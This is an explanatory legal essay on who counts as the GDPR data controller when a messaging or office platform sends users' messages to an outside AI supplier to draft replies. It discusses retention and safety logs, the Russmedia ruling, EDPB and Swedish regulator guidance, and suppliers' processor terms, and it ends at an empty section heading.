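# Who is the data controller when a platform sends its users' content to an outside AI service

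## What happens to the content, and the roles the law offers

Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines the controller as the person or organisation that decides why and how to use information about people (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Most of the law's duties fall on the controller. It needs a legal ground for using the data, and it must tell people about that use and respond when they ask to see, correct or delete their data. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and regulators have enforced it since May 2018. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

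In *The European Union general data protection regulation*, an overview first published in 2019, Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain that protections have to follow the data, so a company that hands personal data to a supplier must vet the supplier and limit by contract what it may do. They also expected the GDPR to push companies towards keeping data use in-house. Generative AI has had the opposite effect. Messaging, dating, social and office platforms now send what their users write to other companies' models, which summarise it, answer it or draft a reply. People disagree about who the controller is in these cases.

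Ana, a hypothetical user of a messaging app, gets a message from her friend Ben saying that his test results are back and he starts treatment on Monday. She doesn't know what to say, so she presses a button marked "suggest a reply", and the app offers a draft that she can send, edit or ignore. The company behind the app (the platform) pays another company (the AI supplier) to run the model that wrote the draft, which the platform did not build. Ben did not press the button and may not know it exists.

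### One press of the button

Before Ana presses anything, the thread sits on servers that the platform owns or rents from a cloud company. (This assumes the app's operator can read messages. In an end-to-end encrypted app, only the phones hold readable text, so Ana's phone would have to send it out.) When she presses, the platform's software selects the most recent messages, perhaps ten or fifty, depending on the number someone at the platform chose. The selection includes Ben's news and any other messages in that range, which might mention someone who is not in the conversation.

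The software then combines the messages with an instruction to the model, such as "draft a short, warm reply", and perhaps Ana's name and language. It may also look up and add older messages or calendar entries that seem relevant, a step engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, points out in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* that this extra material may contain personal data too. Everything is still on the platform's machines at this stage. Ana sees the button and the draft but not the combined text.

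The platform then sends the package to the AI supplier through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. From then on, the data are on machines run by the supplier or its subcontractors. OpenAI, for instance, uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests that arrive at its EU and US addresses, so that decryption happens inside the chosen region. A company that Ana has never dealt with, and that the platform did not hire, can therefore handle Ben's words before they reach the model.

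Qualifying business customers of OpenAI can choose a region for their data, but that choice does not always determine where the model runs. If a customer chooses Europe, OpenAI can both store the content and run the model there. If it chooses the United Kingdom, OpenAI stores the content in the country but does not offer to run the model there, and may process the content and hold it temporarily elsewhere.

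The next step is inference, which means running a trained model on an input to get an output. The supplier's computers turn the text into numbers, pass them through the model and produce the reply a fragment at a time. Inference does not change the model. Using the data to change it would be training, and OpenAI has not trained its models on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. OpenAI's machines may still keep encrypted intermediate results from inference for up to 24 hours, so that a second request beginning with the same text can reuse them.

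The model runs alongside safety checks, mostly classifiers, which are programs that label text as violent, sexual or otherwise unwanted. If the platform buys access to its model through Microsoft's Foundry cloud service, Microsoft checks both the prompt and the output in real time and filters them according to set thresholds. Separately, Microsoft's systems and staff analyse prompts and outputs for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a customer is breaking the rules.

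The safety log is often the copy that the supplier keeps longest. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs may contain the prompt, the response and the labels that the classifiers attached. If a classifier marks Ben's message as a sign of self-harm, the supplier then holds a statement about his health that neither he nor Ana wrote. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions that include enforcing its usage policy, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

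A platform can sometimes avoid having its users' content logged, because suppliers offer approved customers "zero data retention", under which they keep no prompts or responses after processing a request. But this offer has narrowed for the strongest models. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 among the models that require 30-day retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises otherwise. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and defended it as essential against attacks spread over many requests.

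To address the same concern, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different system, in which the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, where only the customer's keys can unlock it. Automated checks still run across related requests, but OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images for manual review under any setting if a classifier flags them as possible child sexual abuse material.

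Who stores the log also depends on how the platform buys the model. For Anthropic models that require data retention, the retained data stays with Amazon when a customer uses the model through Amazon's cloud, and with Google when the customer uses Google's. The AI supplier can therefore be two companies, one that built the model and one that hosts it.

The draft then goes back to the platform's servers and on to Ana's phone. If she sends it, it becomes an ordinary message, with a copy in the thread and another on Ben's phone. If she ignores it, the platform may still keep it, for example to measure how often people accept the suggestions.

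The supplier may keep another copy for reasons unrelated to safety. Some of OpenAI's interfaces keep data, which it calls application state, so that a conversation can continue later. Its Responses interface stores response data for at least 30 days unless the customer switches storage off. Its chat completions interface, which does much the same job, stores none by default. Its Conversations interface keeps content until the customer deletes it. A platform engineer's choice between these interfaces, perhaps made in a single line of code, can determine whether the supplier keeps a second record of Ben's news for a month.

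### What the law calls these things

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. Ana and Ben are both data subjects, Ana because the thread and the draft are partly about her. A person can be identified indirectly, so deleting Ben's name from the thread might not be enough. His job, home town and date of treatment could still identify him. His message is also "data concerning health", one of the GDPR's special categories, and anyone who processes such data needs an additional ground, such as the person's explicit consent.

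A platform might be able to strip out so much that the text no longer counts as personal data in the supplier's hands. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Revisions to GDPR and Other Digital Rules* reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed a similar rule for the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for a company that the law bars from identifying the person, or that could do so only with disproportionate effort. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition instead, while the European Parliament had yet to settle its position. The outcome may not matter much for a reply button, because a private conversation is full of names, places and habits, and a platform that removed them all would get a poor draft back.

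Processing covers almost anything one can do with personal data. The list in Article 4 includes collection, storage, retrieval, use, disclosure by transmission and erasure. Nearly every step behind Ana's button is on that list. The platform retrieves the thread and discloses it by transmission, and the supplier uses it, stores it in a log and eventually erases it. The definition covers "any operation or set of operations", so it is arguable whether one press of the button is one act of processing or eight.

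The controller is whoever "alone or jointly with others" determines the purposes and means of the processing, meaning why and how it is done. Parties that make those decisions together are joint controllers. A processor is a person or organisation that processes personal data on a controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, clarifies two points in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). A processor must be a separate entity from the controller, so the platform's own engineers are not its processors. A controller does not need access to the data, so a supplier whose staff cannot open the prompts can still be a controller.

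A processor may make some practical choices of its own, such as which hardware to use, without becoming a controller. The guidelines call these the "non-essential means". The essential means are the choices that belong to the controller, and much of the debate about AI suppliers is over where the line between the two falls.

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, a third party is anyone other than the data subject, the controller, the processor and the people who work under their direct authority. Ben is a data subject with respect to his own words, so he is not a third party there, although most people would call him one because the feature is a matter between Ana and the app. He has every right that the GDPR gives data subjects. The AI supplier is a third party if it is a separate controller, but not if it is a processor.

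The UK version of Article 4, in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), repeats the EU definitions of personal data, processing, processor and third party. Its definition of controller differs only at the end, where it refers to section 6 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers processing required by statute. No statute requires Ana's platform or its supplier to process the content.

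### Facts before labels, one operation at a time

Nearly every contract for AI services assigns these roles, but the contract terms are not decisive. Under the EDPB guidelines the roles are functional, meaning they depend on what each party actually does in a specific situation, and the allocation "as such is not negotiable". Contract terms can still help to identify the controller. The guidelines cite an Advocate General of the EU's Court of Justice, who warned in a case about Jehovah's Witnesses that too much formalism would make the rules easy to circumvent. For the same reason, the guidelines interpret "controller" broadly, to avoid gaps in the protection of data subjects.

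The ICO applies much the same test, asking who has "genuine, real-life influence and control" over the purposes and means. Its paper is a consultation setting out its emerging thinking, so it carries less weight than final guidance. The Board's guidelines went through consultation and are final, but they are also regulators' interpretation of the law, and a court can interpret it differently.

Both regulators tie the role to particular processing, so one company can hold different roles for different uses of the same text. The ICO gives an example close to Ana's case, in which company A builds a model and runs it on its own cloud for its customer, company B. A alone is the controller when it collects data and trains the base model. When A runs the model to produce outputs for B, the ICO treats B as the controller and A as its processor if B has meaningful influence over the overarching decisions;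 otherwise the two may be joint controllers. If A wants to use what B's customers type in to train later versions, that is a new purpose outside B's original instructions, for which A would be a controller in its own right.

The ICO warns against grouping activities that have different aims or risks, so the steps behind Ana's button need to be considered separately. The platform alone decided to offer the feature and how much of the thread to send. Running the model serves the platform's purpose, by means that the supplier designed. The supplier decides what the safety log is for and how long it is kept by default, though in some cases the platform can ask for a different period. The copy in application state exists because the platform chose one interface over another, or did not change a default. Each step involves Ben's sentence about his treatment, and the controller may differ from one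 step to another.

### Which duties come with which role

Much depends on the answer, because the GDPR distributes its duties by role. The table shows the main ones.

| Duty | Controller | Joint controllers | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis (Articles 6 and 9) | Needs one, and an additional ground for health data | Each must make sure that it has one | Relies on the controller's |
| Information (Articles 13 and 14) | Must tell Ana and Ben what happens to their data | Agree who tells them, and make the essence of the agreement available | No duty towards them |
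| Answering requests (Articles 15 to 22) | Must answer | Agree who answers, but Ana and Ben can turn to any of them | Must help the controller to answer |
| Security (Article 32) | Yes | Yes, each of them | Yes |
| Contracts (Articles 26 and 28) | Must choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees and bind them in writing | Must have an arrangement that divides the duties | Must have the written contract, and needs the controller's authorisation to hire sub-processors |
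| Fines (Article 83) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for breaches of the duties that apply to it |

Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the basic principles or people's rights. The ceiling is half that for breaches of the rules on security and contracts with processors. Under Article 82, people who suffer damage can also claim compensation, but a processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places specifically on processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions.

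A processor that goes beyond its instructions and starts to set its own purposes counts as a controller for that processing, and regulators can also punish it for exceeding the instructions. This rule keeps a supplier from making a controller's decisions while bearing only a processor's lighter duties. It works only if someone can establish what the instructions were, which may be hard for a platform that clicked through the supplier's standard terms.

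The difference matters to Ben if he learns about the button and wants his message deleted from the safety log. If the supplier is only a processor, he has to ask the platform, which then has to get the supplier to act, and the supplier owes him no explanation. If the supplier is a controller for its logs, alone or with the platform, he can ask it directly, and it should have told him about the log unless an exception applied. He would first have to find out who the supplier is, and the app might not name it.

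There are four possible answers. The controller may be Ana, because she pressed the button, or, if the feature is part of an office tool, the business customer that bought it. It may be the platform, with the AI supplier as its processor; the ICO says many companies in the market describe their dealings this way. The platform and the supplier may be joint controllers, since neither could produce the draft without the other. Or they may be separate controllers, the platform for the feature and the supplier for what it does with the text for its own purposes.

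## The view that the user or the business customer is in charge

A platform can make a good case that Ana is the controller. Ben sent his news to her, and she pressed the button because she wanted help answering it. She will also decide what to do with the draft. The platform has no interest in Ben's treatment and cannot tell why Ana wants help. On this view, the button is like a spellchecker, whose maker doesn't decide what people write to their friends. Ana decides the purpose of the processing, which is the "why" in the GDPR's definition of a controller, and the platform is her processor.

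Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court (the CJEU) whose proposals its judges can reject, reasoned in much the same way about Russmedia, a Romanian company that owns an online marketplace. According to the CJEU's press release *Electronic commerce and the GDPR* (2025), he concluded that such a marketplace is only a processor of the personal data in its users' adverts, though it is the controller of data about the advertisers who register with it. LexBlog's *CJEU ruling heralded as “landmark” GDPR judgment turns on a specific set of facts* reports his reason: the advertiser alone set the advert's purpose, since Russmedia did not know why anyone would post it. On the same logic, Ana's platform would be the controller of her account details and a processor of her conversations.

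Szpunar also thought that a marketplace in this position need not check every advert before publication. His argument is somewhat persuasive for messaging too, because requiring apps to search every conversation for health data would do little to protect Ben.

The case for treating Ana as the controller is weaker on how the data is processed. She decided that she wanted a draft, but she did not choose how many messages to send, which company would receive them or how long that company would keep them, and the app did not show her. Under the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors, those choices are among the essential means reserved to the controller. The guidelines also allow a company to sell a standard service and remain a processor, but only if the controller receives a detailed description of the service and actively approves it. Ana saw only three words on a button, so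 she approved very little.

### The household exemption

Even if Ana were the controller, the GDPR would probably not apply to her. Article 2 excludes processing by an individual in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". Recital 18, in the preamble, gives letter-writing, keeping addresses and social networking as examples, if they have no connection with a professional or commercial activity.

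The Court of Justice has kept this exemption narrow. In 2003, under the law that preceded the GDPR, it refused the exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish worker who had put up web pages about her colleagues, because the pages were open to an indefinite number of people. In 2014 it refused the exemption to František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the public footpath outside.

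Ana's case looks different from both. She is answering a friend in a private conversation, and the text goes to a few companies that handle it for the app. If that were enough to lose the exemption, almost everyone who uses webmail would lose it too. Her position would be weaker if Ben were a client of her physiotherapy practice, because she would then be using the app for work, or if she posted his news on a public profile.

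The exemption does not extend to the companies. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers or processors that provide the means for people's personal activities. Because the recital mentions processors, a platform can accept that the GDPR applies to it and still claim to be only Ana's processor. But then the only controller would be Ana, whom the law exempts, so nobody would owe Ben a controller's duties, and the platform would owe him little beyond security.

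That would be a bad result for Ben, but it does not by itself make the platform a controller. Lawmakers meant the exemption to leave people without GDPR claims against their friends. Ben would have no such claim if Ana had read his message aloud to her sister and asked how to reply. To hold the platform responsible as a controller, one has to show what it decided for itself, which is what the Court looked at in Russmedia.

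### The Russmedia judgment

On 1 August 2018 an unknown person placed an advert on Russmedia's site publi24.ro that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. According to the CJEU's *Data protection* (2025), a press release on the judgment, a court in Cluj-Napoca awarded her €7,000, and a higher court then ruled for the company, holding that it merely hosted what its users wrote. She appealed again, and the Court of Appeal in Cluj asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law.

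The Court's Grand Chamber ruled on 2 December 2025 and did not follow Szpunar. According to the Court's monthly case-law digest (CJEU, 2026), a person or company is a controller only if it influences the processing for its own purposes. A marketplace can meet that test if it publishes personal data for commercial or advertising purposes that go beyond the service it provides to the advertiser.

The Court found evidence of such purposes in Russmedia's terms of use. The company reserved the right to use, distribute, reproduce, modify and translate whatever its users published, to transfer it to partners and to remove it, all without having to give a reason. It was therefore not publishing the adverts solely on the advertisers' behalf. The Court treated these reserved rights as sufficient, without asking whether Russmedia had sold or reused this particular advert.

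Russmedia helped determine the means of processing by providing the marketplace. The Court held that an operator also takes part in deciding how adverts spread when it sets their presentation, duration, headings or ranking. Russmedia was still a controller even though it obviously did not share the advertiser's aim of harming the woman, because accepting anonymous adverts had made it easier to publish her data without her consent.

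Russmedia also could not escape responsibility just because somebody else had written the advert. The Court thought that allowing this would defeat the GDPR's purpose of giving people effective and complete protection. One part of the platform's case against Ana therefore fails, since "the user wrote it" is no longer a defence on its own.

The Court held that Russmedia and the advertiser were joint controllers. Woods (2025) explains in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that they did not need to have made their decisions together, and that their shares of responsibility could differ. She sees the ruling as a development of earlier cases such as *Fashion ID*, which concerned a website that embedded Facebook's "Like" button.

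The ruling, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reproduces in *CJEU Case C-492/23*, requires the operator to identify adverts that contain sensitive data before publishing them and to check whether the advertiser is the person the data concern. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse the advert unless the advertiser can show that the person gave explicit consent or that another exception applies. The operator must also take security measures to stop other sites from copying such adverts.

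Russmedia's other defence was hosting immunity. Under the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that stores content for its users is generally not liable for it if it does not know that the content is illegal and acts quickly once it does. But the directive does not apply to matters covered by data protection law, and the Court held that the immunity cannot limit a controller's duties under the GDPR. The GDPR's own wording supports the opposite conclusion, because it applies "without prejudice" to the directive's liability rules. Cisse and O’Connell (2026), in *EU – Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?*, describe these provisions as a circle that the Court broke in the GDPR's favour. A marketplace can still rely on the immunity in matters other than data protection.

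Some scholars think the Court was badly wrong. Mast (2026), in *Responsibility in the Platform Quadrangle*, finds neither its arguments nor its outcome convincing and fears that the ruling could demolish "cornerstones of internet law". In any case, the immunity would be of little use to Ana's platform, because it concerns content that a company stores at a user's request, and Ben's complaint would be that the platform sent his stored message to someone else.

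### From a public advert to a private thread

Russmedia published an advert for anyone on the internet to see, whereas Ana's platform sends part of a private conversation to one supplier and shows the result only to her. How far the judgment reaches depends partly on whether publication was essential to the court's reasoning.

Several commentators doubt that the ruling is limited to adverts. Woods points out that many sites have terms as broad as Russmedia's and that many control how content is promoted. In her view, the Court seems to have listed its criteria as alternatives, so any one might be enough. Cisse and O'Connell find little in the judgment that would stop its reasoning from applying to ordinary posts. They also read the Court as holding that Russmedia is the sole controller when it passes content to third parties for its own purposes, although the Court's own summary does not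 mention this. If they are right, the point matters a great deal for a platform that sends messages to an AI supplier, but the platform would reply that it sends them for Ana's purposes.

In one respect, Ana's platform also has more influence than Russmedia, which published an advert that its user had written. The platform's software puts together the text that goes to the model, and Ana never sees it. The platform chose the company that receives the text.

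The best evidence for the narrower reading comes from Hamburg's data protection authority, which otherwise applies the ruling well beyond marketplaces. In *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026), Der Hamburgische Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit accepts that the ruling can apply to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, but only because their users can publish content to an unlimited audience. It regards users who publish in this way as controllers too. In *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, Korpisaari (2026) stresses the anonymous advertiser, the obvious harm, the sensitive data and the company's commercial interest in spreading the advert. Ana, by contrast, is not anonymous and means Ben no harm.

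Most of these facts, however, explain why the Court imposed such strict duties more than why Russmedia was a controller at all. When the Court worked out what the marketplace had to do about the risk, it stressed that any internet user could read and copy the advert. A messaging platform could therefore be a controller without having to vet conversations as Russmedia must vet adverts. The Hamburg regulator takes a similar approach to social media. It thinks that, because of freedom of expression, platforms generally cannot be required to check private users' posts in advance without a specific reason.

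The platform has a better argument about purposes. If its terms allowed it to use messages only to deliver them and to produce the drafts users request, it would not have the freedom to exploit content that counted against Russmedia. Korpisaari thinks platforms with more limited rights might not be joint controllers in the same way, and Woods also leaves this open. The Hamburg regulator is harder to satisfy. It describes the rights that Facebook and YouTube reserve as similarly broad, although Facebook's terms limit the licence to providing its products, and YouTube's to running and improving the service.

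Every processor hopes to profit from its service, so attracting users or helping to sell subscriptions can't be enough to show that the button serves the platform's own purposes. Otherwise, every processor would be a controller. A stronger reason to treat Ana's platform as a controller is that it designed the feature, offered it to everyone and decided what data would go where, with no other controller in a position to approve those choices. This argument applies even if the platform's terms are modest, but accepting it would require the Court to go a step further than it did in Russmedia.

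In the same judgment, the Court accepted that people who advertise their own sensitive data may thereby give explicit consent, but not when a third party places the advert. By the same reasoning, pressing the button may count as Ana's consent to the use of what she wrote about herself, but she cannot consent for Ben.

The EDPB has since issued relevant guidance, adopting the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September. The DSA is the Digital Services Act, the EU law that took over the e-Commerce Directive's immunity rules. The guidelines cover marketplaces and adverts containing personal data under a separate heading in the part on advertising, which suits those who want to confine the ruling to that setting.

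The Board's position on recommender systems better supports the other side. Some platforms must offer users a feed that does not depend on profiling. The Board expects them to present the options equally, avoid nudging users towards profiling, and stop profiling those who decline it. The user chooses the feed, but the platform still has these duties. Ana's case is not quite the same, because a profiled feed is based on profiling the person who chose it, whereas her button uses what Ben wrote.

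In its report on the consultation before the final text, the EDPB (2026) also notes support for its position that legitimate interests may be a legal ground when platforms search for illegal content on their own initiative. Only a controller needs a ground of its own, so the Board evidently sees the platform as the controller of such searches. If Ana's platform scans her thread for abuse before sending it to the model, it would be hard to say she asked for the scan. The comparison has limits because the DSA's preamble excludes private messaging from the definition of an online platform.

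Lawyers disagree about whether the DSA would have protected Russmedia. The DSA applies "without prejudice" to data protection law, whereas the older directive excluded the subject. Korpisaari expects the same result under the new wording, as do Cisse and O'Connell, but LexBlog suggests it may leave room for broader protection.

UK courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it was issued after 2020. Woods also mentions an older Northern Irish case, *CG v Facebook*, which suggests that hosting immunity could apply to data protection claims there. A British platform could therefore still raise a defence that has failed in the EU, although the question of who decides why and how the data is processed would remain the same.

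### When an employer buys the software

With office software, the customer has a much stronger claim to be in charge. Suppose Ana and Ben are colleagues, and Ben sends his news through the chat tool their employer pays for. The employer decided that staff would use the tool, who would have an account and how long messages would stay on the server. It has a contract with the platform, and its administrators can change the settings. So the employer is normally the controller, and the platform is its processor.

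Ana is not a controller here. She handles the messages under her employer's authority, and Article 29 of the GDPR allows people in her position to process personal data only on the controller's instructions. She could become a controller if she copied Ben's message into another service for her own purposes. The household exemption does not cover the employer, which is not a private individual.

Under Article 28, the contract must describe the processing, including its purpose, its duration and the kinds of data involved, and the platform may act only on documented instructions. If the employer turns on "suggest a reply", it gives such an instruction. The platform can then bring in the AI supplier as a sub-processor, with the employer's authorisation. It has to impose the same data protection obligations on the supplier and remains fully liable to the employer if the supplier fails to meet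 them.

A firm with twelve staff may have no more say than Ana over how many messages go to the model, but the law treats it differently. The firm can read the contract and refuse to buy, and under the EDPB's 2021 guidelines, a small customer's weak bargaining position does not excuse agreeing to unlawful terms.

The arrangement has a clear advantage for Ben, because he knows who his employer is and can ask it what happened to his message. But an employee who has told one colleague about his treatment might not want to raise it with the personnel department.

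### When the platform switches the feature on

If the employer bought a plain chat tool and the platform later added the button to everyone's screen in an update, Article 28(10) covers the platform's decision. It treats a processor as a controller when the processor oversteps its instructions and breaches the GDPR by "determining the purposes and means of processing".

The platform's best defence will be the contract. Its terms may allow it to improve the service or add features, and it can argue that the employer agreed to the button when it agreed to those terms. That argument works better for a faster search or a better spam filter, which help to do what the employer ordered, than for the button. With the button, the platform has started to use the messages for a new purpose, drafting replies, and has given another company access to them. Under the EDPB's 2021 guidelines, a processor cannot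 later change the essential elements of the processing, including who has access to the data, without the controller's approval.

The case is closer if the platform tells administrators a month ahead that the button is coming, shows them how to turn it off, and treats the employer's silence as approval. The GDPR does let silence count for sub-processors. A controller can authorise them in general terms, and the processor must then announce each new one and give the controller a chance to object. But that rule covers who carries out the work the controller has ordered, and it does not allow a processor to order new work for itself. An unanswered email is also a poor substitute for a documented instruction. The platform can avoid the dispute by delivering the feature switched off and waiting for an administrator to turn it on.

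Where Article 28(10) applies, it covers only the processing behind the button. The platform is still a processor for the rest of the chat. It takes on a controller's duties towards Ana and Ben for the drafts, and it cannot rely on the employer's legal ground.

The employer is still responsible, however, for its choice of processor and for the security of the messages. If its IT department notices the feature and does nothing about it for six months, the employer will find it hard to argue that someone else made the decision. If the employer reviews the feature and decides to keep it, it becomes the controller for the drafts from then on, but its decision does not make the earlier ones lawful.

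The AI supplier's position also changes. The platform engaged it as a sub-processor but had no instruction from the employer to pass on. Until the employer approves the feature, the supplier is working for the platform rather than the employer.

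## The view that the AI supplier only follows instructions

In their business contracts, nearly all large AI suppliers name the customer as the controller and themselves as processors that handle the customer's text on instructions. Under these terms, the platform that runs Ana's messaging app is responsible for the draft reply and for everything that went into it.

The arrangement suits the supplier, which has only a processor's lighter duties. The platform still has to justify sending Ben's news about his treatment to another company, so the arrangement does not make the button lawful.

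### Who decides what

The argument starts from the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors, under which only the controller decides why personal data is processed. When a platform adds an AI reply button, it decides the purpose. The supplier earns money from each request, but the guidelines treat a company as a processor if it is only paid for its service and has no purpose of its own for the data.

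Sweden's data protection authority, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten (IMY), has applied this point to AI in its 2025 guidance for public bodies, *GDPR vid användning av generativ AI*. Under the guidance, the supplier of an AI system is a processor by default. The supplier's wish to sell the system does not change that, but using the customer's data to develop the underlying model would.

Both companies may help decide the means of processing, but only the controller may decide the essential ones: which data is processed, whose data it is, how long it is processed, and who has access to it. The processor may decide practical matters, including the details of security.

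The Board illustrates the division with an employer that hires a payroll company. The employer specifies whom to pay, how much and by what date, and how long to keep the records. The payroll company picks its own software and decides which of its staff can open the files, but it is still a processor. A call centre that uses its own systems and receives no detailed security instructions is also a processor, provided its client has judged the proposed security measures adequate.

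Ana's platform fits this pattern quite well, since it decided how much of the thread to send and to whom. The supplier contributed the model, which counts as software under this scheme. That puts a large AI model in the same class as a payroll program, even though the model determines nearly everything about the draft, because the essential means concern the data rather than the quality of the result. The model's design has little to do with whose messages go in.

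The platform's choice of model can affect how long the supplier keeps users' content. Some of Anthropic's strongest models come with 30 days' retention unless Anthropic agrees otherwise, so a platform that picks one of those models also picks the retention period. The supplier sets the default period, and the platform may be able to shorten it. Retention is one of the four questions reserved to the controller, so the supplier has to show that the platform decided it. It does this by pointing out that the platform agreed to the terms.

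### Approving a ready-made service

A company that sells a ready-made service can still be a processor if the customer knows what it is approving, but Ana did not know what she was approving. The Board also expects the controller to ask for any changes it needs. A processor's proposal becomes part of the controller's instructions once the controller accepts it. On this reasoning, the supplier's 30-day default becomes the platform's instruction when the platform signs.

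One of the Board's examples strongly supports the supplier's position. A large cloud company offers completely standardised storage on "take it or leave it" terms that it wrote alone. A customer that stores its own customers' data there is still the controller, because it chose the service for its own purposes. The cloud company is a processor as long as it stores the data solely for its customers and according to their instructions.

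In a stricter example, a municipality buys a worldwide cloud package for its schools, with messaging, calendars and document storage. The Board expects the municipality to make sure the provider follows its specific instructions on storage periods and deletion, whatever the standard service generally offers. An AI supplier with one fixed retention period would fit the earlier storage example more easily than this one.

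Ana's platform is much better placed to approve a service than she was, because its engineers read the supplier's technical documentation and its lawyers can read the contract. If nobody there read them, the platform bears the consequences. The Board holds that a controller that freely accepts a supplier's terms and uses the service also accepts full responsibility for complying with the GDPR.

After the contract begins, a processor must still notify the customer directly of any change to its data processing terms and obtain the customer's approval. Posting the new version on a website is not enough. A supplier that doubled its retention period by editing a help page would have changed an essential element of the processing without the controller's approval, and could no longer say that it was only following instructions.

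### The Swedish report on Eggsplain

In spring 2026 IMY ran a three-month pilot in which it gave free advice to Eggsplain, a Swedish technology company. Eggsplain supplies servers, data centre access and an app store of AI applications that it builds on other companies' models. The report from the pilot, *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026), deals mainly with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of data. In each of its four scenarios, each party's role under the GDPR depends on whose purpose the work serves.

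| What the supplier does | Who normally controls the personal data involved | Supplier's normal role |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on another company's application without adapting it | The customer, for its own use of the application | None, if it never handles the data |
| Fine-tunes the model on its own initiative, for a wider group of customers | The supplier | Controller |
| Fine-tunes the model for one customer, on that customer's instructions | The customer | Processor |
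| Develops the application further with the customer, both deciding why and how | Both | Joint controller |

When a supplier fine-tunes a model for a single customer, the customer states the purpose, selects or provides the training data, and sets the limits for training and testing. The supplier may still choose the tools, the working method and some technical settings.

Pressing Ana's button involves no training, so the report's separate finding on applications already in use is more relevant. As a starting point, IMY treats the customer as the controller for that use, including any personal data in its staff's prompts and in the answers, because the customer decides what to use the application for, which data sources to connect and what to do with the results. A supplier that runs or maintains the technical environment may be a processor for that part.

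This is the clearest support from a regulator for the suppliers' position on prompts, but the report is guidance from a pilot, and IMY expects that new legislation, judgments or EDPB guidance could change its assessment. Eggsplain's customers can run the applications on servers they buy or lease, whereas Ana's platform sends the text to a supplier that may keep a safety log, which IMY did not examine. IMY also had in mind customers that use the application in their own operations. A messaging platform offers its feature to the public, although, like those customers, it decides the purpose and selects the data.

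IMY's 2025 guidance places even more responsibility on the customer. By default, an organisation that uses generative AI is responsible for what the system does with personal data, even when nobody foresaw it. An exception may apply to functions that the organisation expressly rejected and clearly instructed the supplier to leave out. On this approach, the platform would be responsible if the draft on Ana's screen wrongly attributed an illness to Ben.

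The guidance also covers AI that a software company has built into an office package and the customer can activate. According to IMY, activating it does not always start a new kind of processing, because the AI may serve the same function as the software around it. Activation may do so, however, if the AI service records the users' instructions and the answers. IMY acknowledges that customers often have little say over which data such a service can reach, but still expects them to understand the tool well enough to use it lawfully.

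Before the GDPR, France's regulator, the CNIL, proposed that the customer of a cloud service would always be the controller, according to its *Synthèse des réponses à la consultation publique sur le Cloud*. Its 2026 cloud guide instead divides responsibilities based on how much the provider controls and how much the customer can configure, according to TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 19 May* (2026), and the division can change as a project develops. An AI model reached through an API falls somewhere in the middle, because the platform writes the instruction, selects the messages and adjusts some settings but cannot alter the model or, in many cases, the safety checks that run beside it.

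The same digest describes an Italian case with the opposite outcome. A start-up sells employers a plug-in for the workplace chat tools Slack and Teams, which analyses the messages of workers who choose to use it and estimates their stress. Italy's regulator treated the start-up as the controller of the workers' data, even though the employer pays for the service. The employer cannot see the messages analysed or any individual's result, but that alone would not stop it from being a controller. The more likely explanation is that the start-up decided what to look for in the chats and gives its advice directly to the workers.

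### The suppliers' business terms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft assign the roles in almost the same way. The business customer is the controller, or a processor acting for someone else, and the supplier processes the prompts and outputs on the customer's behalf. All three also promise not to train their general models on business customers' content without permission. This promise matters more to the argument than the label "processor", because training would serve the supplier's own purpose.

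The contracts are less clear about what counts as an instruction. Microsoft's data protection terms treat the agreement itself, the product documentation and the customer's use and configuration of the features as the customer's complete instructions, so nobody at Ana's platform has to write to the supplier about Ben's message. Each press of the button is an instruction to process whatever the platform's software has put in the package. This satisfies the requirement that instructions leave a written record, and a service that handles millions of requests probably couldn't work any other way. But it means that most of the instructions are in documents the supplier wrote.

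Retention varies more, even between models from the same supplier. A platform with zero retention has a good argument that it set the storage period itself. But a platform that wants to use one of Anthropic's strongest models without logging needs Anthropic's agreement first.

All three companies ask the customer for general authorisation to use sub-processors, and they publish lists of the ones they use. Under Microsoft's terms, a customer that does not accept a new sub-processor can end its subscription to the affected product. A platform that objects may have to rebuild its feature around another supplier.

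### The Article 28 contract and the companies behind it

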